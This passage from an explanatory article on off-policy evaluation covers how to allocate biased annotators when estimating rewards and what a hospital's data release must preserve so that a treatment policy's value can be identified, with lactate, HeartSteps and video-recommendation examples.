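Suppose doctors choose an action 10% of the time, the log has ten records of it, and 60% of such patients survive. Annotators are too pessimistic and predict 40% survival. The expression is 0.0216 without annotations, falls to a minimum of 0.0187 with four, and is higher with twelve or more than with none. Depending on the bias and the variances, annotations may also keep helping however many are added, help only in a large batch, or never help.

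In a simulated clinical task, the best allocation across four kinds of annotator reduced the mean squared error by 20.58%. In a tutoring task with language models as annotators, the reduction was 10.77%. When Xiang and colleagues had to estimate each annotator's bias from a pilot, similar allocations reduced the error by 19.13% and 8.47%. The pilot used 20 real rewards for every action in every context, and a hospital would not have these rewards for a treatment it has never tried. The researchers leave tests with human annotators to future work.

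### What a data release must preserve

A hospital may keep an excellent log and then ruin it for evaluation by simplifying the data for release. Suppose one patient's lactate, a blood marker that rises when tissues lack oxygen, went from 2 to 4 over six hours, while another's went from 4 to 2. The released record contains only the average, which is 3 for both patients. The two histories are equally common, and doctors are known to have treated half of the patients with each history. In the released log, 60% of treated patients and 60% of untreated patients survived.

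The new policy treats patients whose lactate is rising and nobody else. At least two very different situations could have produced this log.

| | Rising, treated | Rising, untreated | Falling, treated | Falling, untreated | Value of the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment helps when lactate is rising | 90% | 30% | 30% | 90% | 90% |
| Treatment helps when lactate is falling | 30% | 90% | 90% | 30% | 30% |

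The full range of possible values is 20% to 100%, and more patients would not narrow it.

Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026), in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, proved that if doctors had some chance of taking every action the target policy might take, the policy's value can always be identified from a release if and only if, for each action, all the histories merged into one record have the same weight. Here $w(h,a)$ is the usual weight of action $a$, calculated from the full history $h$. In the example, the weight for treatment is 2 when lactate is rising and 0 when it is falling, so a release that merges the two fails this condition. A policy of treating everyone has a weight of 2 for both, so the same release is enough to evaluate it.

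For rewards between 0 and 1, the widest range that one released record can produce is

$$\min_c\;\max_h\;\sum_a\mu(a\mid h)\,\big|w(h,a)-c_a\big|,$$

where $h$ runs over the merged histories and $c$ is the single set of weights that fits them best. Here it is 1. If survival had been 50% in both groups of the released log, the policy's value could have been anything from 0 to 100%.

Adding a column that records "rising" or "falling" would solve the problem without publishing the measurements. Lee and colleagues found a similar case in data from HeartSteps, a study of an activity app. A later version of the study used a threshold of 150 steps in the previous 40 minutes. When the minute-by-minute counts were grouped into five-minute blocks, it was unclear which side of the threshold the count fell on at about 6.6% of 6,590 time points. With half-hour blocks, it was unclear at about 49%. Adding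 the 40-minute total resolved every case.

In a test on video recommendations using labels with up to 64 values, labels based on how the candidate policies would act narrowed the range for comparisons between policies by a median of 93%. Labels based on general user features, or made at random, narrowed it by only 26% to 30%. However, to design labels based on the candidate policies, the hospital must know which policies people will want to evaluate. To allow for evaluating policies nobody has thought of yet, it has to keep the original histories.
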